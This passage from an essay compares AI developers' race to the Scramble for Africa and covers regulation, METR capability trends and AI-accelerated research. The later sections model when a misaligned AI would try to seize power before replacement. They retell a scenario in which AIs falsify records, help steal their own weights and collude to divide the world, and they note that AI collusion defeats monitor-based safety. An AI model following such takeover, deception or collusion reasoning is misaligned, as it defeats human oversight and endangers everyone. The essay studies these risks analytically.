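But governments may want their own companies to win. President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI down, calling the technology vital to national interests, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The FTC's chairman also sits on a White House AI task force that Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes as more concerned with American leadership in AI than with regulation.

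Europe has ambitions as well. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* reports that the EU is planning seven "AI gigafactories", with about €30 billion for them. The Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen, said "tech sovereignty" would need at least €500 billion in total investment. A regulator that hopes to build a leading European AI company might weaken safety rules that would also bind that company, or treat American companies more harshly than safety requires.

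This reply is a fairly strong objection to relying on any one national government. The US government can stop OpenAI, but it has a reason not to if it believes it is racing China. The reply is weaker against relying on many authorities together. Arkansas and California don't run the contest with China, and their courts can act without the president's approval, so they can slow a developer even when the national government would rather not.

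Grande (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that on 30 November the leaders of both developers themselves repeated their calls for stricter rules and pointed to their own recent pauses. This doesn't settle whether the rules they want would be good. Leopold also campaigned for international action against the slave trade, and the campaign won him the right to charge import duties.

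### Suppliers, other states and the public

Companies that supply chips and computing power have less authority than governments, but several racers depend on them. Nvidia sells chips to most frontier developers. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, writes that an earlier FTC inquiry examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Google both supplies Anthropic and competes with it.

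A colonial counterpart is Elder Dempster, a Liverpool shipping line that served Britain's West African colonies and also carried Leopold's Congo trade. Its head was Leopold's consul there. One of its clerks, E. D. Morel, noticed that ships arrived from the Congo full of rubber and ivory but returned carrying mostly guns and ammunition. He concluded that nobody was paying the people who gathered the rubber. He left the company and helped start the campaign that ended Leopold's rule of the Congo.

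Cloud providers may likewise see signs of a large training run that the public can't. They also have more power than a shipping line, because a developer would struggle to replace its chips or data centres quickly. But suppliers profit from the race, and they don't fully control where chips go. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and its general counsel were due to give interviews to congressional investigators on 1 and 2 December. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that one senior Democrat wanted to know how Nvidia's most advanced chips had ended up in China. Traders have found ways round the chip controls, much as they did with the firearms restrictions of 1890.

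States without frontier developers vary greatly in power. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines needed for the most advanced chips. The United Arab Emirates has money and energy, and it has used the rivalry between the United States and China somewhat as Menelik used the rivalry of his day. Its AI company G42 removed Chinese equipment under American pressure and received $1.5 billion from Microsoft in 2024. The next year the American and Emirati governments announced a large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Most countries have nothing comparable to offer and are closer to Samori's position, in which a possible protector cares more about its relations with the rival power.

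African rulers usually did better when Europeans disagreed, since an agreement such as the 1890 treaty left them no rival power to turn to. For outsiders to the AI race, an agreement between Washington and Beijing to slow down would help if the main danger is a disaster caused by haste, but could leave them worse off if the main danger is domination by one or two powers. The EU, at least, wants a say in the terms. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes Brussels as hoping for a global AI deal after the American midterm elections.

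The public has the least direct power, though its votes matter. In a recent AP-NORC poll cited by CBS News, 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will gain the power to subpoena AI companies on 3 January 2027. But someone in Nairobi whose work or safety depends on American AI can't vote in an American election. In that respect, people outside the United States and China are more like Khama's subjects, who had to persuade another country's voters.

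### Karen Hao's "Empire of AI"

The best-known comparison between AI companies and empires is in *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI. Hao argues that the companies take resources that are not theirs, including writers' and artists' work, and use cheap labour to refine them. She also thinks they shape what the public knows about AI by employing so many AI researchers. She says empires justified their expansion by warning that a worse empire would otherwise win, and that AI companies talk about China or one another in the same way.

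Her evidence on labour includes workers in Kenya who labelled violent and sexual text so that OpenAI could filter it. Time magazine reported in 2023 that they took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, while OpenAI had agreed to pay their employer $12.50 an hour. Some described lasting psychological harm.

Hao grants that AI companies have not used violence comparable to that of colonialism. The Kenyan workers could leave, although poverty made that harder, whereas soldiers held the families of Congolese rubber gatherers hostage. Copying a book also leaves the author with the book, even if it reduces her income. Authors can also sue for large sums, which the people who gathered rubber for Leopold could not do. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 a book, to settle a claim over pirated copies.

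The book also contained a serious numerical error. Hao wrote that a planned Google data centre in Chile could use about a thousand times as much water as the local population. The writer Andy Masley showed that this was far too high, and Hao acknowledged a mistake with the units. This weakens her case on water but hardly affects her case on labour. Her comparison best explains how companies treat the people who supply them. It explains less well why the companies hurry, because a monopoly could treat its suppliers in the same way.

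### Who bears the harm

Leopold never visited the Congo. European soldiers and agents died in Africa, but the ministers and shareholders who ordered the expansion were in little danger from it. They could make life in the Congo or Witu much worse without harming Brussels or Berlin.

Some harms from AI fall on outsiders in the same way. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which wasn't trying to build the most capable AI. Engadget reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police. If AI puts many people out of work, the developers' shareholders may well gain from it.

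A catastrophe from misaligned AI would be different, because it would also harm the people who built the system. Amodei has said that AI, if people manage it badly, could be a risk to all of humanity, which includes Anthropic. Miller's comparison puts humanity in the position of colonised Africa, so the developers are among the colonised too. If AI systems struck bargains with one another like the one of 1890, their makers might also be excluded from the negotiations.

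A developer that shares the danger has a reason for caution that Leopold lacked, but it may still take far too much risk. Suppose racing would bring a developer 5 units of benefit, and a disaster would do 100 units of harm to the developer and 10,000 to everyone else. If the developer thinks only of itself, it will race as long as the added risk of disaster is below 5 per cent (5/100). If it counted everyone's losses, it would race only if the added risk were below about 0.05 per cent (5/10,100). When the risk is between those two figures, racing is reasonable for the developer but very bad for the world.

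Outsiders therefore still need governments to restrain developers, even though the developers could die in the same disaster. Outsiders also need to persuade people who think there is no such danger, because a developer who puts the risk at zero will count neither the 100 nor the 10,000.

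## Speed

The geographer Alexander Supan calculated that European powers held 10.8 per cent of Africa in 1876 and 90.4 per cent in 1900. On average, they added about a million square kilometres a year, an area the size of Egypt.

Historians agree more closely on how much of Africa Europeans ruled at the end of the partition than at its start. Oliver (2005), in *The Partition of Africa on Paper, 1879–1891*, writes that Africans ruled more than 90 per cent of the continent in 1879, and that Europeans governed all but a tiny fraction of it by 1900. Boahen, in *L'Afrique face au défi colonial*, puts the share under African rulers in 1880 at only about 80 per cent. A textbook chapter, *The Scramble for Africa, 1880–1914*, puts the European share at barely 20 per cent in 1880 and over 90 per cent by 1914. Part of the disagreement probably comes from places such as inland Angola, which Portugal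 claimed but mostly did not control.

Claims to African territory came in bursts. On 24 April 1884 Bismarck telegraphed his consul in Cape Town that a German merchant's land on the south-west coast was under German protection. Germany then claimed Togoland and Cameroon, and ten months after the telegram the emperor signed Carl Peters's charter for East Africa. These claims grew into colonies totalling about 2.4 million square kilometres, more than four times the size of Germany. Bolt (2016), in *The Partitioning of Africa*, attributes the burst to Bismarck's fear that Britain and France would take everything. The historian John MacKenzie notes that publishers revised the maps of Africa in school atlases every year in the late 1880s and early 1890s.

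### From the map to the ground

Control took much longer. Oliver's *The Partition of Africa on the Ground, 1891–1901* (2005) describes the first expeditions as a few European officers or company officials with a few dozen lightly armed porters. They were too weak to conquer Africans, so they had to negotiate with them, and the continent was so large that the expeditions seldom met one another. Most of the serious fighting came later, when bigger forces reached the interior.

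| Place | Claim | Approximate date of control |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoto Caliphate, northern Nigeria | British company treaty, 1885 | 1903 |
| Igbo country, southern Nigeria | British protectorate on the coast and lower Niger, 1885 | 1910 |
| Forests of Côte d'Ivoire | French colony, 1893 | About 1915 |
| Inland Angola | Portuguese border treaties, 1886–91 | After 1915 |
| Inland Libya | Italian annexation, 1911 | Early 1930s |

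The last column is rough because "control" can mean a garrison, a tax collector or the end of fighting. Bolt explains that societies without a central ruler often held out longest because nobody could surrender for all of them. For example, when the British defeated one Igbo group, another would rise up.

In 1905, twenty years after Peters got his charter, German East Africa had 403 German officials and soldiers, or about one for every 2,500 square kilometres. The Maji Maji rebellion began that year and took the Germans two years to suppress. Ernst Nigmann, a former major in the colonial force, listed 235 battles in the colony between 1889 and 1910.

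### Expeditions and telegrams

Governments could often settle a dispute over a place faster than their agents could reach it. Marchand took two years to get to Fashoda, but Britain and France ended the crisis within seven weeks of his meeting with Kitchener. Peters spent about a year on the expedition that took him to Buganda, but the negotiations that made his treaty there worthless took about two months.

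The telegraph made this possible, but it did not reach everywhere. South African History Online's *31 July 1879* dates the first cable link between South Africa and Europe to that day, but West Africa was connected later. Hansard records that in July 1885, five months after the Berlin Conference closed, a member of Parliament was still asking what the government had done about a cable to the west coast. EAUMF's *May 24, 1887* reports that the Eastern Telegraph Company set up a subsidiary that year to connect Britain's West African colonies. So when Nachtigal beat Hewett to Cameroon by five days in 1884, neither the British nor the German government could have ordered its envoy to stop in time.

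Fast messages could also carry bad information. On 5 July 1898, New Zealand's Evening Post printed a report sent from London the day before that Marchand had reached Bor, on the upper Nile (*The French Designs on the Upper Nile*). The report was almost certainly wrong, because Marchand's route joined the Nile well downstream of Bor.

Fast messages did not always calm a crisis. TheArticle's *How telegraphy reshaped international politics* describes how, in July 1870, Bismarck checked that the army was ready and then shortened a telegram about the French ambassador's meeting with the Prussian king. He released the curt version to the press, and France declared war within a week.

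Somebody still had to enforce an order sent by telegraph. In April 1899, after reports of massacres, Paris ordered the arrest of Captain Paul Voulet, who was leading an expedition towards Lake Chad. Lieutenant-Colonel Klobb took until July to catch up with Voulet, who had him shot.

Diplomacy was sometimes too slow. Britain and Portugal took about fifteen months to agree their Congo treaty of 1884. By then Leopold's agents had collected many treaties, and within a few months the United States and France had recognised his flag.

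### How fast AI is improving

The most widely used measure of AI's pace is METR's time horizon. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and has models attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. A two-hour horizon therefore means that a model has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. The model may finish such a task in minutes, so the horizon does not measure how long it can work.

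*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) estimated that AI time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, every 131 days since 2023, and about every 196 days over the whole series, which starts in 2019. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) gave "roughly every four months". Doubling every 89 days would produce about 17-fold growth in a year, compared with less than fourfold growth at 196 days.

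| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Growth in 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 17-fold | 71-fold |
| Four months | 8-fold | 23-fold |
| 131 days | 7-fold | 18-fold |
| 196 days | 3.6-fold | 7-fold |

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis published in November by the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. A plausible systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, because an error that doubles every model's horizon does not affect the growth rate. The growth rate would be wrong if the error grew with task length, for instance if METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more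 data.

Equal proportional increases in a model's time horizon are not equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that nearly all tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. A model could therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, so some of the early doublings may have been relatively easy.

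METR's newest assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models did worse where success is hard to check. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

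In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the METR trend with OpenAI's data on the tasks its staff give to AI. Between June and October, the length of task that AI completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than the trend would predict. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a computer can mark them. Four months at one company is a short record, but real work is closer than benchmarks to what most people want to know about. The gap between benchmarks and real work is a little like the gap between the territory Europeans claimed on a map of Africa in 1890 and the places where their officials could collect a tax.

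### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Anthropic has promised extra security and monitoring by the time AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI means recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI). In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), the company reported no sustained twofold speed-up due to AI.

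METR examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, by the company's own index of test results. METR's overall estimate was that improvement had become about twice as fast, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

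The two findings conflict less than they seem to. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, or 0.72, then AI alone would give a speed-up of about 1.7, which is below Anthropic's line. But at the top of METR's range, the same calculation gives 2.6. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's Ajeya Cotra thought the line had probably been crossed already.

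Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so Naam's objection applies here too. METR gave little weight to the most dramatic figure, which came from informal staff polls in which some people thought the latest model made them up to twelve times as fast.

### Power plants and chip factories

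The physical side of AI moves more slowly. Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia took about ten years to build. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. If task length doubled every four months, it would grow about a thousandfold in that time. Data centres can be quicker. xAI set up its first Memphis site in 122 days in 2024, but it used an existing factory building.

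European powers had the same problem. Leopold won recognition for his Congo territory long before engineers built the railway around the Congo rapids, which took from 1890 to 1898.

A shortage of chips or electricity could therefore slow AI considerably, but perhaps not soon. Companies ordered much of today's capacity years ago, and better algorithms get more out of the chips they already have. METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months. But it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the investigation.

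### Response time and rate of change

Whether a government is too slow depends on how much changes while it makes up its mind. Let T be the time it needs to respond, and D the time in which the thing it is responding to doubles. By the time the response arrives, that thing has grown by a factor of

2^(T/D).

The Fashoda crisis lasted 45 days. Even if one navy's strength relative to the other's had been doubling every ten years, which would have been extraordinarily fast, it would have changed by less than 1 per cent in that time. So when Delcassé gave way, the balance of power was almost exactly what it had been when the crisis began.

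If a treaty on AI takes eighteen months to negotiate and the doubling time is four months, T/D is 18/4, or 4.5, and 2^4.5 is about 23. If the best model could handle a 16-hour task when talks opened, the best model at the signing could handle one of about 360 hours, or nine working weeks. This doesn't make it 23 times as dangerous, but negotiators who began by discussing systems that do two days' work would finish by discussing systems that do a whole project.

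Eighteen months is quick for a treaty. The START talks on nuclear weapons took from 1982 to 1991 to produce one, and neither side's strategic arsenal doubled in that time. Something that doubles every four months would double 27 times in nine years, growing more than a hundred-million-fold. Such a large figure is mainly a reason not to extend the trend that far.

Legislation has the same difficulty. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 without specific rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them during the legislative process. The Commission gained its powers over these models in August 2026. Even at METR's slow long-run rate, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete would have grown about 900-fold between those dates.

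Governments spend most of a negotiation reaching agreement rather than sending messages, so phones and video calls don't speed it up much. But governments could write rules that are easy to revise. The Anglo-German treaty of 1890 drew lines across land that neither side had properly mapped, and let the two governments adjust them later to suit local conditions. An AI treaty could similarly let a technical body change the treaty's thresholds without another ratification.

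Rivals could also stop the change while they negotiate. Kitchener and Marchand did this when they left both flags flying and waited for orders. A temporary halt to the largest AI training runs would be similar, but each side would need to check that the other had stopped. A six-week pause by a single company would do less, because it lasts about a third of a doubling time and competitors can keep going.

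### If progress slows

If task length doubled every year, it would grow less than threefold during an eighteen-month negotiation. If it doubled every two years, it would grow by about 70 per cent. Governments have managed changes of that size before, so the bargaining of the 1890s would be a better guide to what AI diplomacy could achieve. If AI instead sped up its own development enough to cut the doubling time to two months, task length would grow about 500-fold, and agents that act at machine speed could leave even less time to respond in a crisis.

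Slower progress would not make governments bargain for the right things. European powers had enough time to negotiate over Africa but used it mostly to divide the land. But if progress slowed because developers had to wait for new factories and power stations, each side could at least see much of what the other was building, often years before it was ready.

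## When the rivals are AI systems

A race among AI developers might lead to a race among their systems. Several misaligned AI systems would then compete for computing power and influence, leaving humanity in the position of the African societies whose land Europeans divided. This is a hypothesis about future systems. Nobody has shown that any existing AI has a lasting goal of its own that it would fight another AI to achieve, and nearly all comparisons between such a contest and the Scramble are inferences.

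*The polarity problem*, a draft paper from a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, distinguishes a future shaped by one superintelligence from a future shaped by several that cooperate or fight. Miller's essay is about a single superintelligence, but AI systems can compete with each other only in a future with several.

People build the AI systems, own the chips and can replace one model with another, so they would start with an advantage that African rulers never had over Europeans. This advantage may keep the systems under control, but it also gives a misaligned system a reason to act before it loses the chance.

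### Acting before replacement

The condition for claiming territory early also applies to an AI system that is deciding when to try to seize power. Let q be the chance that, while the system waits, its developer replaces or retrains it or a rival AI overtakes it. W is the value of a later attempt, L is the loss from missing the chance, and N is the value of an attempt now, which already allows for the chance of failure. Acting now is better when

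q > (W − N)/(W + L).

Suppose success is worth 100 to the system, and both failure and replacement are worth 0. An attempt today would have a 10 per cent chance of success, so N = 10. After a year of gathering resources, an attempt would have a 60 per cent chance, so W = 60. The threshold is 50/60, or about 83 per cent.

If the system has a 10 per cent chance of being replaced each month, q over the year is 72 per cent and it should wait. If the monthly chance is 15 per cent, q is 86 per cent and the system should act at once, even though nine attempts in ten would fail. A faster race among developers could therefore lead their systems to act sooner, while they are still weak and people can stop them.

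The system has less reason to hurry if its successor might share its goals. With a 30 per cent chance of that, the risk that matters to it falls from 86 to 60 per cent, so it should wait. Developers can also make replacement less bad for a system. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. If a system valued this at 8, the threshold would rise from 83 to 96 per cent. But the promise would mean little to a system that cares only about some outcome in the world, not its own survival.

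A weak system might also prefer to bargain. If q is 95 per cent, waiting is worth only 3 and an early attempt is worth 10, so a guaranteed offer worth 15 beats both. The offer might be a developer's promise of future computing power in return for the system's admitting that it is misaligned. If the system doubts the promise, it should accept only if it thinks the developer is more than two-thirds likely to keep it. A system that already had a 60 per cent chance of seizing power would reject the offer, so developers would do best to make such offers early.

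One commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* doubts that such a bargain would work with an AI that is helping to build its successors. People would need a reliable way to check the AI's work, and the commenter isn't optimistic about any existing proposal. The AI would be the weaker party at this stage, and it would have doubts too. Lobengula's experience with Rhodes's agents shows how little a spoken promise may be worth to someone in that position.

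If one AI tried to seize power and failed, developers would probably tighten their controls on all the others, much as the Transvaal bought large quantities of modern weapons after Jameson's raid failed. A more patient misaligned system would therefore have a reason to stop a hasty one, perhaps by reporting it to people.

### What would make an attempt worthwhile

The example assumes a system that wants power and plans how to get it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out what this assumption requires in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*

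| Condition | A system that would not meet it |
|---|---|
| It can make plans and choose among them. | A program that only sorts photographs |
| Its plans drive its behaviour. | A chatbot that can write a plan but doesn't act on one |
| It keeps to a plan long enough to carry it out. | An agent that keeps drifting to other tasks |
| It considers plans for gaining power. | An agent that never thinks of copying itself to another computer |
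| It cares about outcomes in the world. | A system that cares only about following a rule |
| It cares about them over a long enough period. | An agent that must finish some code in ten minutes and has no later aim |
| Its best plan for gaining power looks better to it than its best alternative. | An agent that expects to fail and is content with its present work |

Carlsmith expects developers to build systems that meet most of these conditions, because a good AI employee would need to plan and to care about results. He is much less sure about the last condition, which he illustrates with the example of an employee who could steal $10 million from her company. She has a 50% chance of success, and if she succeeds, she will have to live in hiding. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, how bad it would be to get caught, and how happy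 she is in her job.

His framework can be written as a rough formula. Let p be the chance of success, A the value of the power gained, I the system's dislike of what it must do to get it, F the cost of failure and S the value of staying obedient. An attempt is worthwhile when

p(A − I) − (1 − p)F > S.

With A = 10, I = 3, F = 4 and S = 2, an attempt with a 50 per cent chance of success (p = 0.5) is worth 1.5, so the system stays obedient. If p rises to 0.9, its value rises to 5.9 and the system makes the attempt.

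Much of the older writing on AI risk described a superintelligence that could take over easily and in many ways. Carlsmith points out that two of the terms are then almost irrelevant, because the system has little reason to worry about failure and can choose a method it doesn't mind using. Even a slight preference for more power would then be enough to motivate a takeover.

When several systems have similar strength, competition could make an attempt either more or less attractive. Rivals lower p, and a system that needs allies must share what it gains. But rivals may also lower S, because a disobedient system could overtake an obedient one.

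Carlsmith thinks a superintelligence might not gain a decisive strategic advantage if other powerful AIs keep it in check. But people would then depend on those other AIs, which might team up or each stop obeying people for its own reasons. Companies train their models in similar ways, so if one company's system is misaligned, the others may be too.

### A scenario with several AIs

In the AI Futures Project's scenario about superhuman AIs, three American companies are within a month of one another in early 2027. A Chinese company, DeepCent, is more than six months behind, but it steals an American model and uses it to build its own, Deep-1.

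In September the leading American company's newest system, Agent-4, is better than any human at AI research and has goals that its developers did not intend. It expects the developers to discover this, so it secretly helps Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. Deep-1 is also misaligned. The two systems form a joint organisation of hundreds of thousands of copies, in which each system depends on the other and so has less reason to betray it.

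After a leak exposes the danger, the US government orders Agent-4 and a competitor's system, Elara-3, to test each other. Agent-4 has altered its own records, and human experts find the results ambiguous. The president has it shut down anyway. A surviving copy publishes Agent-4's weights and offers its help to the leaders of several dozen countries. More than a dozen governments, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse to sign an American inspection agreement and begin using Agent-4, which gains influence over their armed forces. These governments accept its offer because they fear American domination more than they fear the newcomer, which is roughly why Leopold's offer worked.

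By late November Agent-4 and Deep-2, an improved version of Deep-1, put their chance of taking over at only 10 per cent. Elara-3 has far more computing power and will soon surpass them. They first try to provoke a wider war. Iran bombs a data centre in the United Arab Emirates, but the American response is limited, so the two systems offer Elara-3 a deal. Deep-2 will get half of outer space and Agent-4 a quarter. Elara-3 will keep Earth and the last quarter for the United States and its allies.

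The three systems design a fourth, Consensus-1, to enforce the deal. Most governments think they are signing an arms-control treaty, and only the most senior American officials know about the division of space. The treaty at first requires about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing to be shut down. The deal holds, and the Chinese government and other authoritarian governments later fall. They had learned too late that the AIs they relied on had traded them away, much as Germany traded away Witu in 1890.

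The comparison with 1890 is weaker for humanity as a whole, because Elara-3 is aligned and bargains on people's behalf, whereas no African ruler had a representative in the Anglo-German talks. If all three systems had been misaligned, people would have had no representative either, and the systems would have had no obvious reason to leave them Earth.

The scenario's main author is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. He thought the deal could plausibly have collapsed into a world war, and he chose the version in which it holds largely because that was easier to model. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, found the scenario a bit too fast and too optimistic. It is useful for working out what the systems might want from one another, but it doesn't show that these events are likely.

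### Whether rival AIs would fight

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways groups of AI systems can fail. Systems with the same goal may fail to coordinate, systems with different goals may come into conflict, and systems that people want to keep apart may collude. The paper defines conflict as any outcome that could be improved for one system without making another worse off. War nearly always fits this definition, because the two sides could have agreed to the same settlement without the destruction.

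Hammond and colleagues name two of the main reasons costly conflicts happen. Each side may be unsure what the other will do, or neither may be able to make a promise the other can rely on. The second problem is worse when power shifts quickly. Suppose two systems, A and B, want resources worth 100, and a war would destroy 20 of them. Each has an even chance of winning today, so fighting now is worth 40 to each. In six months A's chance will fall to 20 per cent. B could then expect 64 from a war, so it would accept no settlement that left A more than 36. A does better by fighting now. Both would prefer a permanent deal that gave A 45 and B 55, but B could break it once it was stronger.

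European powers seldom faced this problem in Africa, but AI systems might, because their relative strength could change in months. The scenario's treaty shuts down most AI chips so that neither side can get much stronger while both sides build something to enforce the agreement.

### Dividing or merging

Britain and Germany could divide East Africa because each could see whether the other had crossed the line. Two AI systems could divide data centres or money in a similar way. But the main threat to each would be the other secretly improving itself, which such a division would not prevent. They would also need limits on research and a way to check them, much like a treaty between governments. Even the colonial division broke down after the powers went to war in 1914. They fought in Africa too, and Germany lost all its colonies there.

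AI systems might have better ways to make promises believable. Hammond and colleagues mention that these systems might be able to inspect one another. In a 2004 paper on "program equilibrium", the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how this could work in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, although both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Suppose two programs can read each other's code, and each follows the rule "cooperate if the other program is identical to me, and otherwise betray it". Both then cooperate. If a programmer altered one of them to betray the other, the programs would no longer be identical, and both would betray.

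This would be much harder with large AI models. Two systems from different companies would not be identical, and reading billions of weights doesn't reveal what a model will do. A system could also show its rival one model and run another. Hammond and colleagues say that most results in this area are still theoretical.

Rival systems could instead build a joint successor that pursues both sets of goals. An equal split of the 100 units of resources would give each side 50, compared with 40 from fighting. The promise would also be easier to keep, because neither original system would be in charge afterwards. But both would have to trust the design, and in the scenario even the AIs that build Consensus-1 aren't entirely sure they have succeeded. States have rarely tried anything similar. The closest colonial example is probably the New Hebrides in the Pacific, which Britain and France ruled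 jointly from 1906, each with its own police and courts.

Copies of the same model might cooperate without any of this. An AI facing a copy of itself could reason that the copy will probably make the same choice, so if it cooperates, the copy probably will too. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, but a system might use it anyway.

Successful bargains among AIs could be bad for people. Hammond and colleagues warn that several proposed safety methods rely on AI systems not cooperating, for instance when one model monitors another for signs of deception. Such monitoring works only if the monitor reports the other model's deception even when both models would gain from a deal.

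### Commitment races

Being able to make binding promises could also make conflict worse, because AI systems could use the same ability to make binding threats. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that AI systems might hurry to commit themselves before their rivals do, sometimes with disastrous results.

The payoffs from the earlier game of chicken show why. A player who commits to standing firm gets 5 if the rival then yields, but if both have committed, each gets −20. Let c be the chance that the rival commits too. Committing is worth 5 − 25c. A player who doesn't commit gets −2 if the rival does, and 1 if neither does and both yield, so not committing is worth 1 − 3c. Committing is better when

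c < 4/22, or about 18 per cent.

A threat is therefore worth making only while the rival probably hasn't made one, so each system has a reason to make its threat as early as possible. If both systems reason this way, both may commit before either has learned much about the other.

Kokotajlo's argument applies to systems that choose only by expected consequences. Such a system makes the same choice whether or not a rival deliberately left it with bad options. If the rival has already committed, giving in is worth −2 and resisting −20, so the system gives in, which makes it an attractive target. A person or a government might resist out of anger, and a reputation for doing so can protect them.

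British ministers could have abandoned Edward Grey's 1895 warning to France, though doing so would have embarrassed them. An AI system that could rewrite itself might make a stronger commitment by issuing a threat that it was unable to withdraw.

Kokotajlo described his own claims as vaguely stated and weakly held, though a year later he called the problem one of the most important to think about. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argues that a superintelligence could protect itself by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. In April 2025 its author found a possibly fatal flaw in the argument. The revised claim is that the solution might prevent a disaster when two sides' commitments overlap slightly.

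An older proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, shows how this could work. Suppose a system thinks 10 units should be split equally, but its rival demands 6. The system could accept 80 per cent of the time and otherwise refuse, leaving both with nothing. The rival would then get 4.8 on average, less than the 5 it would get from an equal split. If the rival asked for only 5.2, the system could accept 95 per cent of the time, so a small disagreement about fairness would rarely prevent a deal. Both sides would still have to carry out some of their refusals, and the method may not help against a system that has committed to accept nothing less than 9.

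### Language models in conflict games

Experiments give some evidence about how language models handle conflict. In 2024, Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models in games where several AI agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. An agent gains immediately by taking more, but the resource collapses if the group takes too much. Hammond and colleagues report that even the best models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 per cent of cases. Those models are now old, and newer ones may well do better.

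Rivera and colleagues (2024) had AI agents run eight imaginary countries. All five models they tested escalated conflicts in some form, even when the scenario started neutral and peaceful options were available. Lamparth and colleagues simulated a crisis between the United States and China and found that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more detailed study in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender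 to full nuclear war. The simulation occasionally created an accident by replacing a side's chosen action with a more violent one, and only that side knew it was an accident.

At least one side threatened or signalled the use of nuclear weapons in every game. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. The models reached full nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times accidents escalated GPT-5.2's already extreme choices to full nuclear war. These two cases resemble Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance", but here the escalation being risked actually happened.

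No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7 per cent of choices. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. Delcassé, by contrast, withdrew from Fashoda when he saw that France would lose.

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline and won six of eight with one. With a deadline, its median peak on the escalation scale, which runs up to 1,000 for full nuclear war, rose from 175 to 900. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's restraint as weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. This fits the preemption condition, since waiting is worth little to a player who will lose when time runs out.

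These results are weak evidence about AI systems with goals of their own. The models were playing national leaders in a dangerous crisis, and the scenarios supplied their aims. No lives depended on their choices, and they may have treated the crisis as fiction. Each scenario had its own story, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the story. The models also behaved quite differently. Claude often did more than it had announced once nuclear weapons were involved, while GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained without a deadline. The choice of model and the wording of the task may therefore affect the outcome as much as anything common to all AI.

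### The July 2026 agents

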